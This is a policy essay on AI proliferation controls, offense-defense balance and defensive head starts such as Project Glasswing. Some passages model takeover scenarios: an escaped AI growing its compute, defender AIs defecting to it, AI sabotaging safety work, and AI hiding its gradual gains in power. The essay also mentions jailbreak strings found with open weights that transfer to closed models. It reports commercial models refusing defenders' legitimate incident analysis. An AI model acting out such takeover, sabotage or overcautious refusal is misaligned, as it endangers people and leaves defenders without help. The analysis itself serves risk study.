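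His plan works best in a "sweet spot", where AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but still can't disempower humanity, given the precautions people take. He admits there may be no such period, or that it may pass too quickly. AI may also learn to speed up AI development well before it can help much with safety. If developers will slow down only for a limited time, he sees a case for doing it in the sweet spot, when AI could make the most of the extra time. In a sequel, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he argues for trying extremely hard to automate safety research even though it could fail in many ways, and he still considers restraint extremely important.

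*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, by Seth Herd, is less hopeful even if every AI obeys its owner. Herd thinks that once many groups have AI that can improve itself, whoever attacks first will probably win by hiding while their AI rapidly gets smarter. He therefore expects the first groups with such AI to try to stop others from getting it. If he's right, having many good AIs provides little safety, because one cruel owner could attack while the rest were still hoping for peace.

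### What decides the outcome

The defenders' lead matters most when the attacker can grow. In the chip example, the escaped AI starts with 1,000 chips and a 9 percent chance of success. Doubling its chips four times gives it 16,000 chips and a 62 percent chance. A leading developer with much better models could keep the attacker's odds low for longer, but an open-weight release of an equally good model would immediately remove the developer's advantage in model quality. In a comment on otto.barten and Martin's post, Herd similarly expects such defenses to gain months or years against AGI, but not to hold against AI that can plan and invent at a truly superhuman level.

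A lead helps people little if they can't trust the AI that gives it to them. Carlsmith worries that people may be unable to judge whether AI has done safety work well, that power-seeking AI may sabotage that work, and that any AI strong enough to help may also be strong enough to take over. Suppose the AI running on a tenth of the defenders' million chips joins the escaped AI. The escaped AI then has 101,000 chips, the defenders' remaining 900,000 count as only 9,000, and the attack has a 92 percent chance of success. In this example, losing 10 percent of the defenders' chips to the attacker does far more damage than the attacker's four doublings.

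Byrnes's disagreement with LeCun centers on trust. In *Munk AI debate: confusions and possible cruxes* (Byrnes, 2023), he points out that good AI can't stop bad AI if nobody knows how to make powerful AI good. He thinks LeCun's design would produce AI that pursues its own interests with no regard for people. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023), he adds that researchers might discover and even publish how to build callous AI before anyone learns how to build friendly AI.

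A commenter on the Munk post replies that making superhuman AI safe is probably much easier than Byrnes thinks. The commenter argues that training that leaves an AI free to pursue any intermediate goal usually fails or produces something useless, so developers will have practical reasons to add constraints. That may be true of today's methods, but Byrnes is worried about future designs, and neither of them has tested their claim on an AI powerful enough to settle the matter.

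How much warning people get depends on how the attack begins. A sudden attack by a weak AI would alert everyone, and a failed one might produce the political will that Byrnes expects only after a disaster. An AI that gathers power slowly might give no such warning. *More thoughts on the human-AGI war* endorses the view that it would make many small, hidden moves, none alarming enough to unite people against it. But the post also argues that people can take many steps of their own before such an AI exists.

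Monitoring can make up for some of the missing warning. Suppose defenders have a 30 percent chance of noticing the escaped AI each time it doubles its chips, and shut it down if they notice it. It then has a 24 percent chance of completing four doublings. If better monitoring raises the chance of noticing to 60 percent, the AI's chance of completing four doublings falls to about 3 percent.

With a few hours' warning of a cyberattack, a trusted AI with a large lead might patch a flaw or cut off a server. It couldn't produce a vaccine that quickly, so it has to stop a biological attack mostly before the pathogen is released, by spotting a suspicious DNA order or a hacked laboratory account.

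## Matching the strength of controls to the estimate

Controls on AI are strong enough if they keep the number of uncontrolled capable systems below N*. Choosing a rung of the ladder therefore requires estimating both N* and how many such systems theft, publication and independent training would produce under each rung.

### From N* to a rung

The boundaries in this table are only illustrative, because a badly guarded licensing system might leak more models than a well-run vetting scheme.

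| N* | What the world can bear | Controls that may be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Not even one uncontrolled system | An inspected international halt, plus surveillance if dangerous systems run on ordinary hardware |
| Tens | A few leaks | Licensing and secured weights, with compute monitoring if leaks are common |
| Thousands | Regular leaks | Vetted access |
| Above the number of likely users | A copy for everyone who wants one | Voluntary safeguards with open release |

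An N* of 0.1 can be read as a limit on the average number of systems running. If a halt leaves a 5 percent chance in any year that somebody is secretly running one such system, the average is 0.05, which is within the limit. In the last row, the number of likely users can grow after a release, as hardware gets cheaper and people make smaller versions of the model.

The table doesn't apply if dangerous systems have already spread. If N* is 50 and 500 people have copies, guarding the next model's weights won't reduce the 500. Governments would have to find the copies, restrict the hardware that runs them or raise N* with better defenses. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, hope to exempt personal computers from monitoring, but they think this may not be possible once sufficiently advanced models have proliferated. They also rate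 the technology for monitoring personal computers as not yet ready.

Now suppose an analyst can say only that N* is either 1 or 1,000 at an accepted risk of 0.01 a year. Suppose also that open release would put 20,000 uncontrolled systems into the world, vetted access 300, licensing 50, compute monitoring 5 and a halt 0.1 on average. Vetted access is enough if N* is 1,000, but only a halt is enough if N* is 1. The estimate therefore rules out open release but leaves the other four options to choose from.

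Attaching probabilities to the two values gives an answer, but a very sensitive one. As before, the analyst should average the risk per system, not N*.

| Confidence that N* is 1,000 and not 1 | Combined N* | Weakest sufficient controls |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 500 | Vetted access |
| 99% | 91 | Licensing |
| 90% | 10 | Compute monitoring |
| 50% | 2 | Inspected halt |

Analysts who agree on every existing measurement could still choose different levels of control. The evidence on biology, for example, is not good enough to determine whether someone should be 99 percent or 99.9 percent confident.

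### What each kind of mistake costs

A developer who wrongly withholds a model can publish it a year later, but publishing a model can't be undone. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, add that the developer can't make people install a safer version, and that malicious users have good reason not to. This irreversibility is the best argument for starting with controls that may turn out to be too strong.

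But the argument gets weaker as controls get stronger, because a mistake with the strongest ones may be as permanent as publishing a dangerous model. A government can drop a vetting rule fairly easily, whereas a worldwide surveillance system could help a despot stay in power, as Bostrom feared. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns that AI tools for analyzing large amounts of data could enable social control.

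Overly strong controls also deprive people of the benefits of AI and can leave defenders without good tools. Developers are poor judges of whether these losses are justified. Commey points out that a company with a restricted model keeps its subscription revenue, its usage data and its hold over customers, whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. A company that publishes its weights may gain by setting a standard or undercutting a competitor, while other people are harmed by misuse.

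Controls of similar strength can also carry very different risks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rates four possible futures:

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in, such as lasting dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated international halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government project to dominate AI | High | Low | High | High |
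| Light regulation, much as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| States threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These are judgments by people who favor the halt, so others would fill in the table differently. Still, misuse is low in three of the four futures, which differ in almost everything else, so an estimate of N* for terrorism isn't enough to choose among them.

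People who share an estimate can still reasonably disagree about the right level of control. Suppose three officials agree that licensing would leave a 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe, and that compute monitoring would cut it to 0.1 percent but cost $200 billion a year in lost benefits. The first official values avoiding a catastrophe at $10 trillion, which makes the reduction worth $90 billion a year, so she prefers licensing. The second gives more weight to future generations and puts the value at $100 trillion, which makes the reduction worth $900 billion a year, so he prefers monitoring. The third also uses $100 trillion, but she thinks monitoring would add a 1 percent yearly chance of a permanent dictatorship that would be as bad as the catastrophe. That brings the total yearly risk under monitoring to 1.1 percent, so she prefers licensing.

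### What the published proposals assume

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats AI as often favoring offense, because pathogens multiply quickly and critical infrastructure is patched slowly. Infrastructure software may go without updates for decades because its developer has gone out of business or other equipment needs the old version. The paper also expresses doubt that spending can reverse such a balance, citing the failure of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative to produce a reliable shield against nuclear missiles.

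All this implies a low N* for terrorists and criminals, but the strategy does not call for a halt. As Barnett and colleagues summarize it, states deter one another from building destabilizing AI by threatening to sabotage it, and they keep AI from rogue actors through export controls and better security for weights and algorithms. On the ladder, this is roughly licensing and compute controls, with the threat of sabotage replacing inspections.

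The plan needs the balance to favor defense against some attackers and offense against others. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that security at the main AI projects must be good enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model, but weak enough that rival governments can see what the projects are doing and interfere. Today's huge data centers may meet both conditions. That could change if training needed far fewer chips, or if AI made leading developers much better at protecting themselves.

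The case for a halt rests on two separate assumptions. The first is that defense won't keep up with offense. The MIRI researchers doubt that defensive technology can outpace attackers because it would have to work in every relevant domain, which they call "a very strong requirement". Their argument applies the combining rule, and the low estimates for biology support it. The second assumption is that developers won't be able to control AI that is much smarter than people. If so, even a licensed system in a guarded data center could get out of control at any time, and securing its weights against theft wouldn't help much. Someone who accepts only the first assumption has a good reason to want strict nonproliferation, but a much weaker reason to want a halt.

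A halt would need more than a treaty. Barnett and colleagues list dozens of measures, including tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centers and chip factories, banning some lines of research, and monitoring the location and affiliation of key researchers. Monitoring researchers is already surveillance, though only of a small group of specialists. Most of the plans they review also depend on technology that has no working prototype yet. Their simplest proposal is to stop making new AI chips. Only dozens of highly advanced factories can make them, the factories are expensive and fragile, and rival states could check for themselves that production had stopped. Barnett and colleagues think stopping production might delay dangerous AI by decades if it started early enough.

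Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, think any such agreement would fail. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same AI model can draft legal documents or phishing emails, and nothing they could inspect would change. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American courts held American companies to it. Their precedents are Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control. (According to a footnote, Claude largely wrote the article's middle section, which contains most of the material on AI.)

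But they oppose the spread of AI. They want the United States to deny chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and they cite estimates that control over these inputs could last five to ten years. At home, they want AI developed as fast as possible, with hardly any controls.

On the offense-defense balance, Dodge and Hochberg assume that "the best counter for a sophisticated AI is a better one". This is plausible for a contest between two states, where the size of the lead matters a great deal, but much less plausible for a terrorist with a pathogen, because a better American model can't get people vaccinated in time. Their argument is compatible with almost any N*, since they hardly discuss the attackers for whom N* matters most.

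Some of their evidence also counts against their plan. They describe an alleged scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips through Singapore, and a review that found at least eleven Chinese organizations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. If evasion like this would ruin a treaty, it also weakens a unilateral embargo. Their objection about verification is stronger against rules on how people use the chips they have than against a ban on making new ones, because a chip factory is much harder to hide than a computation.

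### How controls change N* itself

So far we have held N* fixed while changing the controls. In practice, controls also affect the attempt rate and the chance that an attempt succeeds. They reduce the risk only if they cut the number of systems by a larger factor than they raise the danger from each one. Suppose restricting a model cuts the number of uncontrolled systems from 1,000 to 200. If defenders also lose access and attacks become twice as likely to succeed, the risk still falls by 60 percent. If attacks become ten times as likely to succeed, the risk doubles.

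Defenders can lose access even when a company does not mean to exclude them. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Commey describes how the company's response team asked commercial models to help analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands, which the safeguards treated as a request for help with hacking. The team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines. This is only one case, and nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how long they delay defenders. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping the safeguards on commercial models and having a vetted backup ready.

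Releasing a model's weights can also weaken the controls on other developers' models. Seger and colleagues cite researchers who used the weights of two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to find strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose developers hadn't published their weights. How well vetted access works at one company may therefore depend partly on what other companies release.

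### Who withholding delays

Commey models the most common of these choices, whether to publish an AI model's weights. The developer can keep the model behind an interface, give it to selected defenders first and publish it later, publish it with safeguards, or publish it with hardly any. Three groups then use it. Sophisticated attackers can look for a substitute if the developer withholds the model, while opportunistic attackers mostly can't. The third group is a large, scattered set of defenders that includes small organizations and volunteers who maintain software.

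The model assumes that each group has a constant chance per unit of time, λ, of obtaining an adequate substitute by stealing one, training one, copying a hosted model's behavior or downloading a competitor's release. The average wait is 1/λ. Commey's starting values, which are assumed rather than measured, are 0.95 per year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43.

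The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt). If the model is worth *q* to the group, publishing it at the start adds an expected

q × e^(−λt)

to what the group can do at that date. People who would have had a substitute anyway gain nothing. The table shows the results after one year, with *q* equal to 1 unless stated.

| Case | Gain to sophisticated attackers | Gain to defenders |
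|---|---|---|
| Starting values (λ = 0.95 and 0.70) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Defenders find substitutes much faster (0.2 and 1.5) | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Attackers find them faster (2 and 0.5), but the model is worth five times as much to them | 0.68 | 0.61 |

With the starting values, withholding the model hinders defenders more than it hinders sophisticated attackers. That is the strongest argument for openness in the paper, but it leaves out opportunistic attackers. If their λ is close to zero, they gain the full value of the model, 1.0, from release. Whether release makes the world safer then depends on how many opportunistic attackers there are and how much harm they can do.

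Withholding an AI model works best when sophisticated attackers are slow to find substitutes, opportunistic misuse would be severe, and a few selected defenders can protect most people. It works badly when the attackers who matter already have an equivalent system and many independent defenders would each fix something that the developer's chosen partners would miss. In a simplified version of the formal model, release can become better than control if sophisticated attackers find substitutes quickly enough. But if opportunistic misuse or irreversible harm is bad enough, control is still better however quickly those attackers catch up.

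The option of giving defenders a head start works only if they deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If μ is the rate at which they deploy and τ is the length of the head start, the chance of this is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the attackers' rate. With Commey's starting value of 2.5 for μ, a one-year head start succeeds about 70 percent of the time. If μ is 0.5 and attackers find substitutes at a rate of 4, it succeeds only 11 percent of the time, and making it longer barely helps. A promise of a year's head start is thus worth little unless the developer can show how fast its partners patch things.

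With all inputs at their starting values, the best policy was a head start of 1.72 years followed by publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with safeguards was a close second. Commey warns against reading the 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is near the two-year maximum allowed in the analysis. Across the 2,048 combinations of inputs, publication with safeguards was best in 44 percent, the head start in 31 percent and near-unrestricted publication in 7 percent. The share of cases in which keeping the AI model under control was best rose from 2.5 percent in the lowest quarter of the assumed range of opportunistic misuse to 38 percent in the highest.

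The model makes some important assumptions. It assumes that the groups find substitutes independently, whereas in reality one foreign release can supply all of them on the same day. The social cost of a catastrophe is an input, so the model can't be used to estimate how bad one would be. The starting values are also closer to cybersecurity than to biology. They assume that thousands of scattered defenders can turn access into protection, but a village clinic with an excellent biology model still can't manufacture vaccines.

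Evidence on λ is scarce. According to Commey, AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models match the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its 2025 tests, the gap was six to ten months. This suggests that withholding a model gains less time than it used to. But some published models are hard to run. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after announcing it, and recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. A criminal gang might manage that, but most lone attackers couldn't, so the number of uncontrolled systems rises more slowly than the number of downloads.

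### When publication helps attackers more

Commey's rates quantify an older argument. In 2019, OpenAI delayed publishing the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Critics replied, much as computer security researchers would, that attackers would build their own version anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether such arguments from computer security apply to AI.

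They think the answer depends on whether attackers or defenders would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, how many more people will work on a defense after publication, and whether a good defense exists and how hard it is to spread. For software, these factors tend to favor publication. Attackers may well find a flaw themselves, a patch often takes only weeks to write and removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it.

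In other fields, publishing research does less to help defenders. Research on some viruses might help attackers without leading to a treatment, as there is still no vaccine against HIV. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to give up master keys. Publishing how to enrich uranium in the 1960s would have helped countries build bombs, but it would not have helped anyone build a shelter.

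Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that attackers often use AI to exploit social habits. For example, criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Detection is of limited help because attackers can train their AI to avoid the detector, and checking every call would require a lot of surveillance.

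That reasoning is weaker for the AI of 2026 when the target is software, because a model that finds flaws in code produces knowledge that defenders can use to patch them. The reasoning is as strong as ever for biology.

People gain most from publication when they are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in the zone depends on what the developer publishes. A scientific idea mostly helps experts. Code helps people with less skill, and weights help people who couldn't afford to train the model, because publishing them removes nearly all of the cost. Seger and colleagues estimate that training the largest Llama 2 model cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million, while using it to answer a 750-word prompt costs 0.2 to 6 cents.

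Seger and colleagues apply the same questions to whole models and also lean toward offense, with the same caution. They add that users can remove safeguards, in one case by deleting a single line of code, and can retrain a model to be more dangerous than the original. Researchers also understand too little about how these models work to fix many of their flaws. Seger and colleagues conclude that some highly capable models will be too risky to publish, at least at first. Neither paper settles the overall case against openness. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out benefits such as economic growth and scientific progress, which could outweigh a loss of security.

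The two approaches differ most over what to do when someone else is about to publish. Commey counts a competitor's expected release as one way attackers get a substitute, which makes withholding less useful. Shevlane and Dafoe would ignore it and ask researchers to choose the policy they'd want the whole field to follow. Commey's approach better predicts what one developer's decision will change. But if five developers each publish because they expect the other four to, all five models end up in public, even if all five developers would have preferred that none did. Agreements and regulation can change that outcome, so a government estimating the value of withholding shouldn't treat λ as fixed.

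## Judging whether better defense lets controls be relaxed

Controls that suit this year's AI may become too strong if defenses improve, or too weak if dangerous systems spread quickly. Which happens depends on whether N* grows faster than N, which here means the number of uncontrolled capable systems that would exist if nobody tried to stop the spread. Governments can safely drop their controls once N* is above N and likely to stay there.

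### How long the race lasts

Suppose N starts at 10 and doubles every six months, while N* starts at 100 and doubles every year. The world needs no controls at first. But the ratio of N to N* doubles each year, so N overtakes N* after about 3.3 years, when both are near 1,000.

Now suppose N starts at 1,000 and doubles every year, while N* starts at 100 and doubles every six months. At the start, controls have to prevent at least 900 of the 1,000 systems. This time N* catches up with N, and the controls can lapse after the same 3.3 years, when both are near 10,000.

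In general, if one number starts G times as high as the other, and the lower one gains d doublings a year, they meet after this many years:

log₂(G) / d

Growth rates matter more here than starting points. In the first race, halving the initial N delays the crossing by one year. Making N double every nine months instead of every six delays it by more than six years, because N's net gain is then only a third of a doubling a year. So confiscating half of the stolen copies of a model would do much less good than making new copies appear more slowly.

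In practice, N and N* won't grow this smoothly. One open-weight release can take N from a handful to thousands in an afternoon, and one newly discovered flaw can lower N* overnight. Each race also covers only one fixed ability. If next year's models can help with a worse kind of attack, that ability will have its own race, and its N* may be far lower.

### What drives N

Part of the growth comes from cheaper training. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power of AI chips per dollar doubled about every two years, while better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Together, these trends halved the cost of reaching a given level of performance every six or seven months. Training costs for language models seem to have fallen in a similar way. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later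 the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

If halving the cost doubled the number of groups able to train a dangerous model, falling costs alone would double N every six or seven months. But nobody has measured that relationship, and most people who want such a model would rather download one for free. The more important figure is therefore the *open-weight lag*, the time published models take to match the best closed ones.

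The research group Epoch AI put this lag at about 4 months in May 2026. AISI's July estimate for cyber tasks was 4 to 7 months. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) gives 6 to 12 months. The NCSC's forecast that open-weight models will match GPT-6 Astra during 2027 implies a lag of 4 to 16 months. Some of this spread probably comes from measuring different things, since a model can match another on short tests and still be worse at a long attack. The difference matters a lot for planning, because a defense that takes 6 months to install arrives 6 months early if the lag is a year, but 2 months late if the lag is 4 months.

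### Buying time instead of stopping the spread

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that AI may soon make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that a single success could be terrible. But she thinks that trying to indefinitely prevent such AI from spreading would fail and would take away much of people's freedom.

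Toner's argument depends on the difference between two policy targets. A *frontier target* is whatever the most capable models can do at the time. Few organizations can train such models, and training requires enormous computing clusters that governments can find. A *fixed-capability target* is a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. That ability keeps getting cheaper to develop, so the authorities have to watch more people every year. Toner compares this to a world where nuclear bombs needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start with a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to investigate anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

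She would rather use what she calls the adaptation buffer. Once a leading model shows a dangerous ability, society knows roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and has time to prepare before the ability spreads. Much of this preparation doesn't need AI. Governments could stockpile protective equipment, help infrastructure companies rework their security, and plan how the economy would recover from a large cyberattack. They could also lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access for a while or by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier so that preparation starts sooner.

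Toner therefore supports some restrictions. She disagrees with *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper she is answering, mostly about whether the restrictions can last. She admits that the buffer may be too short, especially if progress is very fast or if a new technique suddenly improves models that people already have. She doesn't apply the argument to AI that might take over, since people have no experience of adapting to that.

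Her case is strongest where defenders can finish the work within the buffer, and weaker for something like a pandemic. Suppose that releasing a model would create 5,000 uncontrolled systems, N* is 50, and better defenses double N* every year. N* would take 6.6 years to reach 5,000, and a one-year buffer covers only 15 percent of that. Society would have to choose between years of restrictions, with the growing intrusion Toner describes, and a risk far above the accepted limit. Toner gives a good reason to start on the defenses immediately, but not a reason to accept that risk.

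### What the Mythos Preview head start achieved

In April 2026, Anthropic tried something close to Toner's strategy. Through Project Glasswing, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations, rather than to the public, so they could repair important software before attackers had similar AI. The organizations included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). In June, Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more, as it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). OpenAI likewise gave its hacking model, 5.5-Cyber, only to trusted firms.

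The partners soon found more flaws than they had expected to handle. Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports over 10,000 serious ones. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. The model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Security experts checked 1,752 of them and found that 91 percent were real and 62 percent were both real and serious. By the date of the update, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75.

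Human labor limited how fast flaws could be fixed, because people had to reproduce each one, write a report and design a repair. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic expected many more patches to follow, because developers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public.

The public record shows few fixes. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, reports that Anthropic's ledger of findings held 37,966 entries by November 2, of which 217 were marked as fixed. In the preceding eight weeks, the ledger had gained almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, as of October, people had reviewed only about 6,000 of some 29,000 candidate flaws. Anthropic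 then launched a scanning service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received.

It would be too harsh to call the whole program a "staggering failure", which is how this looks to VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity. The ledger appears to cover only Anthropic's open-source scan, and Mozilla alone fixed more flaws in one version of Firefox than the ledger lists in total. The ledger also misses some fixes, since VulnCheck has traced 442 publicly cataloged flaws to Anthropic. Another 1,670 findings were duplicates, and any of those flaws that someone else found and fixed first are still fixed. But even if the true number of fixes were five times the ledger's figure, it would be less than 3 percent of the findings.

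Who owned the code seems to have mattered more than how capable the model was. Using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, companies patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mainly because they were repairing their own software.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges that this model crossed the threshold set by Mythos Preview. If he's right, the adaptation buffer lasted only four or five months, but he is interpreting the evidence rather than reporting a measured match between the two models.

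GLM-5.3 was capable enough to be dangerous. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment by Epoch AI on the *patch gap*, the time between publishing a repair and delivering it to users. GLM-5.3 studied repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, worked out what was wrong with the old code, and built attacks on six recent versions of Firefox. An attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read the files on a user's computer. Firefox was one of the best successes of the head start, yet an open-weight model could still use the published repairs to attack it.

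Other software stayed vulnerable for longer. The two critical flaws in PHP, the language that most websites use, became known only in October, six months after the head start began. According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, experts had raised the possibility of such an attack as early as 2004, but nobody could make one work until AI helped. Details leaked before the patch was ready, and the internet company Cloudflare saw attempted attacks rise from thousands to millions. A team led by an OpenAI program released repairs within a day of the announcement, but the first patch didn't cover older versions. In the same week, the software company GitLab fixed a maximum-severity flaw that had been in 12 years of releases.

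The months of restricted access may not have prevented a disaster. Lambert had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, with more incidents but no sudden change in the kind of risk. After October he largely stood by this, though nervously. VulnCheck reported that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws.

Neither point shows that the head start was useless, because attackers had had GLM-5.3 for only about two months and the cataloged flaws are the ones defenders already knew about. The head start seems to have raised N* for attacks on organizations that maintain their own code, but to have done much less for everyone who depends on volunteers or old software, and attackers can choose to target the second group.

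### How far a lead protects everyone else

A buffer is less important if the leading developers can keep protecting everyone with better AI. Pilz and colleagues explain how those developers can stay ahead even as AI gets cheaper. More efficient computing lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more people can reach it (the *access effect*). It also increases the performance that a given budget buys, so the biggest spenders reach new abilities first (the *performance effect*).

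Suppose a large company, a small company and an individual all keep their budgets constant. As efficiency improves, the large company is the first to train a model with some dangerous ability. The small company follows, then the individual, but by then the large company has a better model. In practice its lead can grow, because large companies also tend to increase their spending and keep their best methods secret. The large company could therefore use its newer model to find and fix vulnerabilities before others exploit them with models like its older one.

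The lead only helps if people install the repairs. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The leading model finds 95 of them, and the best open-weight model finds 60, all among the 95. If the maintainers have fixed all 95 before the open-weight model appears, attackers using it find no unfixed flaws. If the maintainers have fixed only a random third of the 95, attackers still find about 40, even though the leading model's advantage in skill is the same.

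Pilz and colleagues also describe a limit they call a performance ceiling. Software that recognizes handwritten digits has been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more barely improves it and small developers catch up. When a dangerous ability reaches its ceiling, the leader can no longer rely on having a better model. It may still be able to run more copies, but otherwise the outcome depends on whether the ability favors attack or defense.

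In software, the ceiling could favor defense. Hindustan Times' *The war between businesses and hackers enters a perilous new phase* reports Mozilla's claim that Mythos Preview could find every bug that a human could. If a later model could find every flaw, and developers used it before shipping their programs, attackers with an equally good model would have nothing left to find. In biology, having a better model than attackers may not help defenders much, even well below the ceiling. For example, Pilz and colleagues write that even a much stronger model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a fairly weak one.

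### Choosing which technologies to speed up

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed *defensive acceleration* in 2023. He wants to speed up technologies that make the world easier to defend, preferably ones that don't require handing power to a central authority. He would build broad protection in advance rather than wait, as Toner does, for a leading model to reveal a threat. Encryption is a good example because it protects users without anyone watching them.

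In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion, which is very close to raising N*. Society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it when it happens, or remedy the damage afterward. With an attack on a power grid, for example, it could make the attack illegal and harder to attempt, keep intruders away from the controls, and have spare transformers ready. Spare transformers are easy to neglect because they don't stop the attack, but they can keep a blackout from becoming a catastrophe.

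One defense that might be accelerated is *formal verification*, which is proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement. Sundararajan describes how Anthropic used it on over 100 open-source libraries and found bugs that had survived trillions of test runs. A proof covers every possible input, including ones no attacker has thought of. It can therefore end the race between attackers and defenders over a particular piece of code, provided the stated requirement is the right one and nobody changes the code afterward.

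The Firefox experiment is a good reason to be careful with the word "defensive". A published repair protects the users who have it but also shows attackers how to target everyone else. Developers can reduce this risk by delivering repairs to users as soon as they publish them. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* describes a similar problem with PHP, where a demonstration video was accidentally released and others worked out the attack before the patch arrived. An unpublished list of thousands of flaws is also worth stealing, so a program that finds flaws much faster than anyone fixes them creates another danger.

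Attackers can choose the domain with the weakest defenses, so people who want to accelerate defense also have to find the most neglected domain, which may not be the easiest or most profitable to improve.

### Cyber Shield and the pace of deployment

The British government has a more ambitious plan for using AI in defense. In May 2026, GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, proposed a national system that would use AI agents to find and respond to cyberattacks at machine speed. Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reports that GCHQ wants the system operational within five years and expects it to cover energy, water, healthcare, transport and finance.

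The NCSC published more detail on the program, called Cyber Shield, in July. The Record reports that "red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend against attacks as they happened, with each organization controlling the agents on its own systems. ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* says the NCSC plans to test these tools with the government and critical industries before moving to versions that companies can sell widely. The NCSC also wants the AI to be reliable and explainable enough that owners will let it make significant changes to their live systems.

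This order is sensible, given the harm a mistaken defensive action can do, but it's slow compared with the spread of AI. By the NCSC's own forecast, open-weight models will match Astra perhaps four years before Cyber Shield is fully operational. Some parts of Cyber Shield may be useful much sooner, and an estimate of N* for 2027 should include only those.

The program could also run into the same bottleneck as Glasswing. Kevin Marriott of the security company Immersive asks in Professional Security who will act on all the weaknesses a national scanner finds. Rik Ferguson of Forescout, another security company, supports the plan but warns that AI can't make up for unpatched systems or confusion over who is responsible for them.

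Even simple defenses take time to reach every machine, because their spread depends on how updates are delivered. In October, someone sent the makers of the main web browsers eight absurdly weak private security keys, one of which was just the number 4. Browser makers could block such keys quickly for all their users, but many Linux systems needed a separate update that somebody had to install.

### When defense requires surveillance

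Some defenses would bring in another kind of control, although people who dislike strict controls on AI often hope that better defense will make them unnecessary. After the PHP flaws, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the repair process was too slow and manual for what was coming. According to Mother Jones, he suggested that governments might have to monitor infrastructure across the internet and perhaps repair other people's servers.

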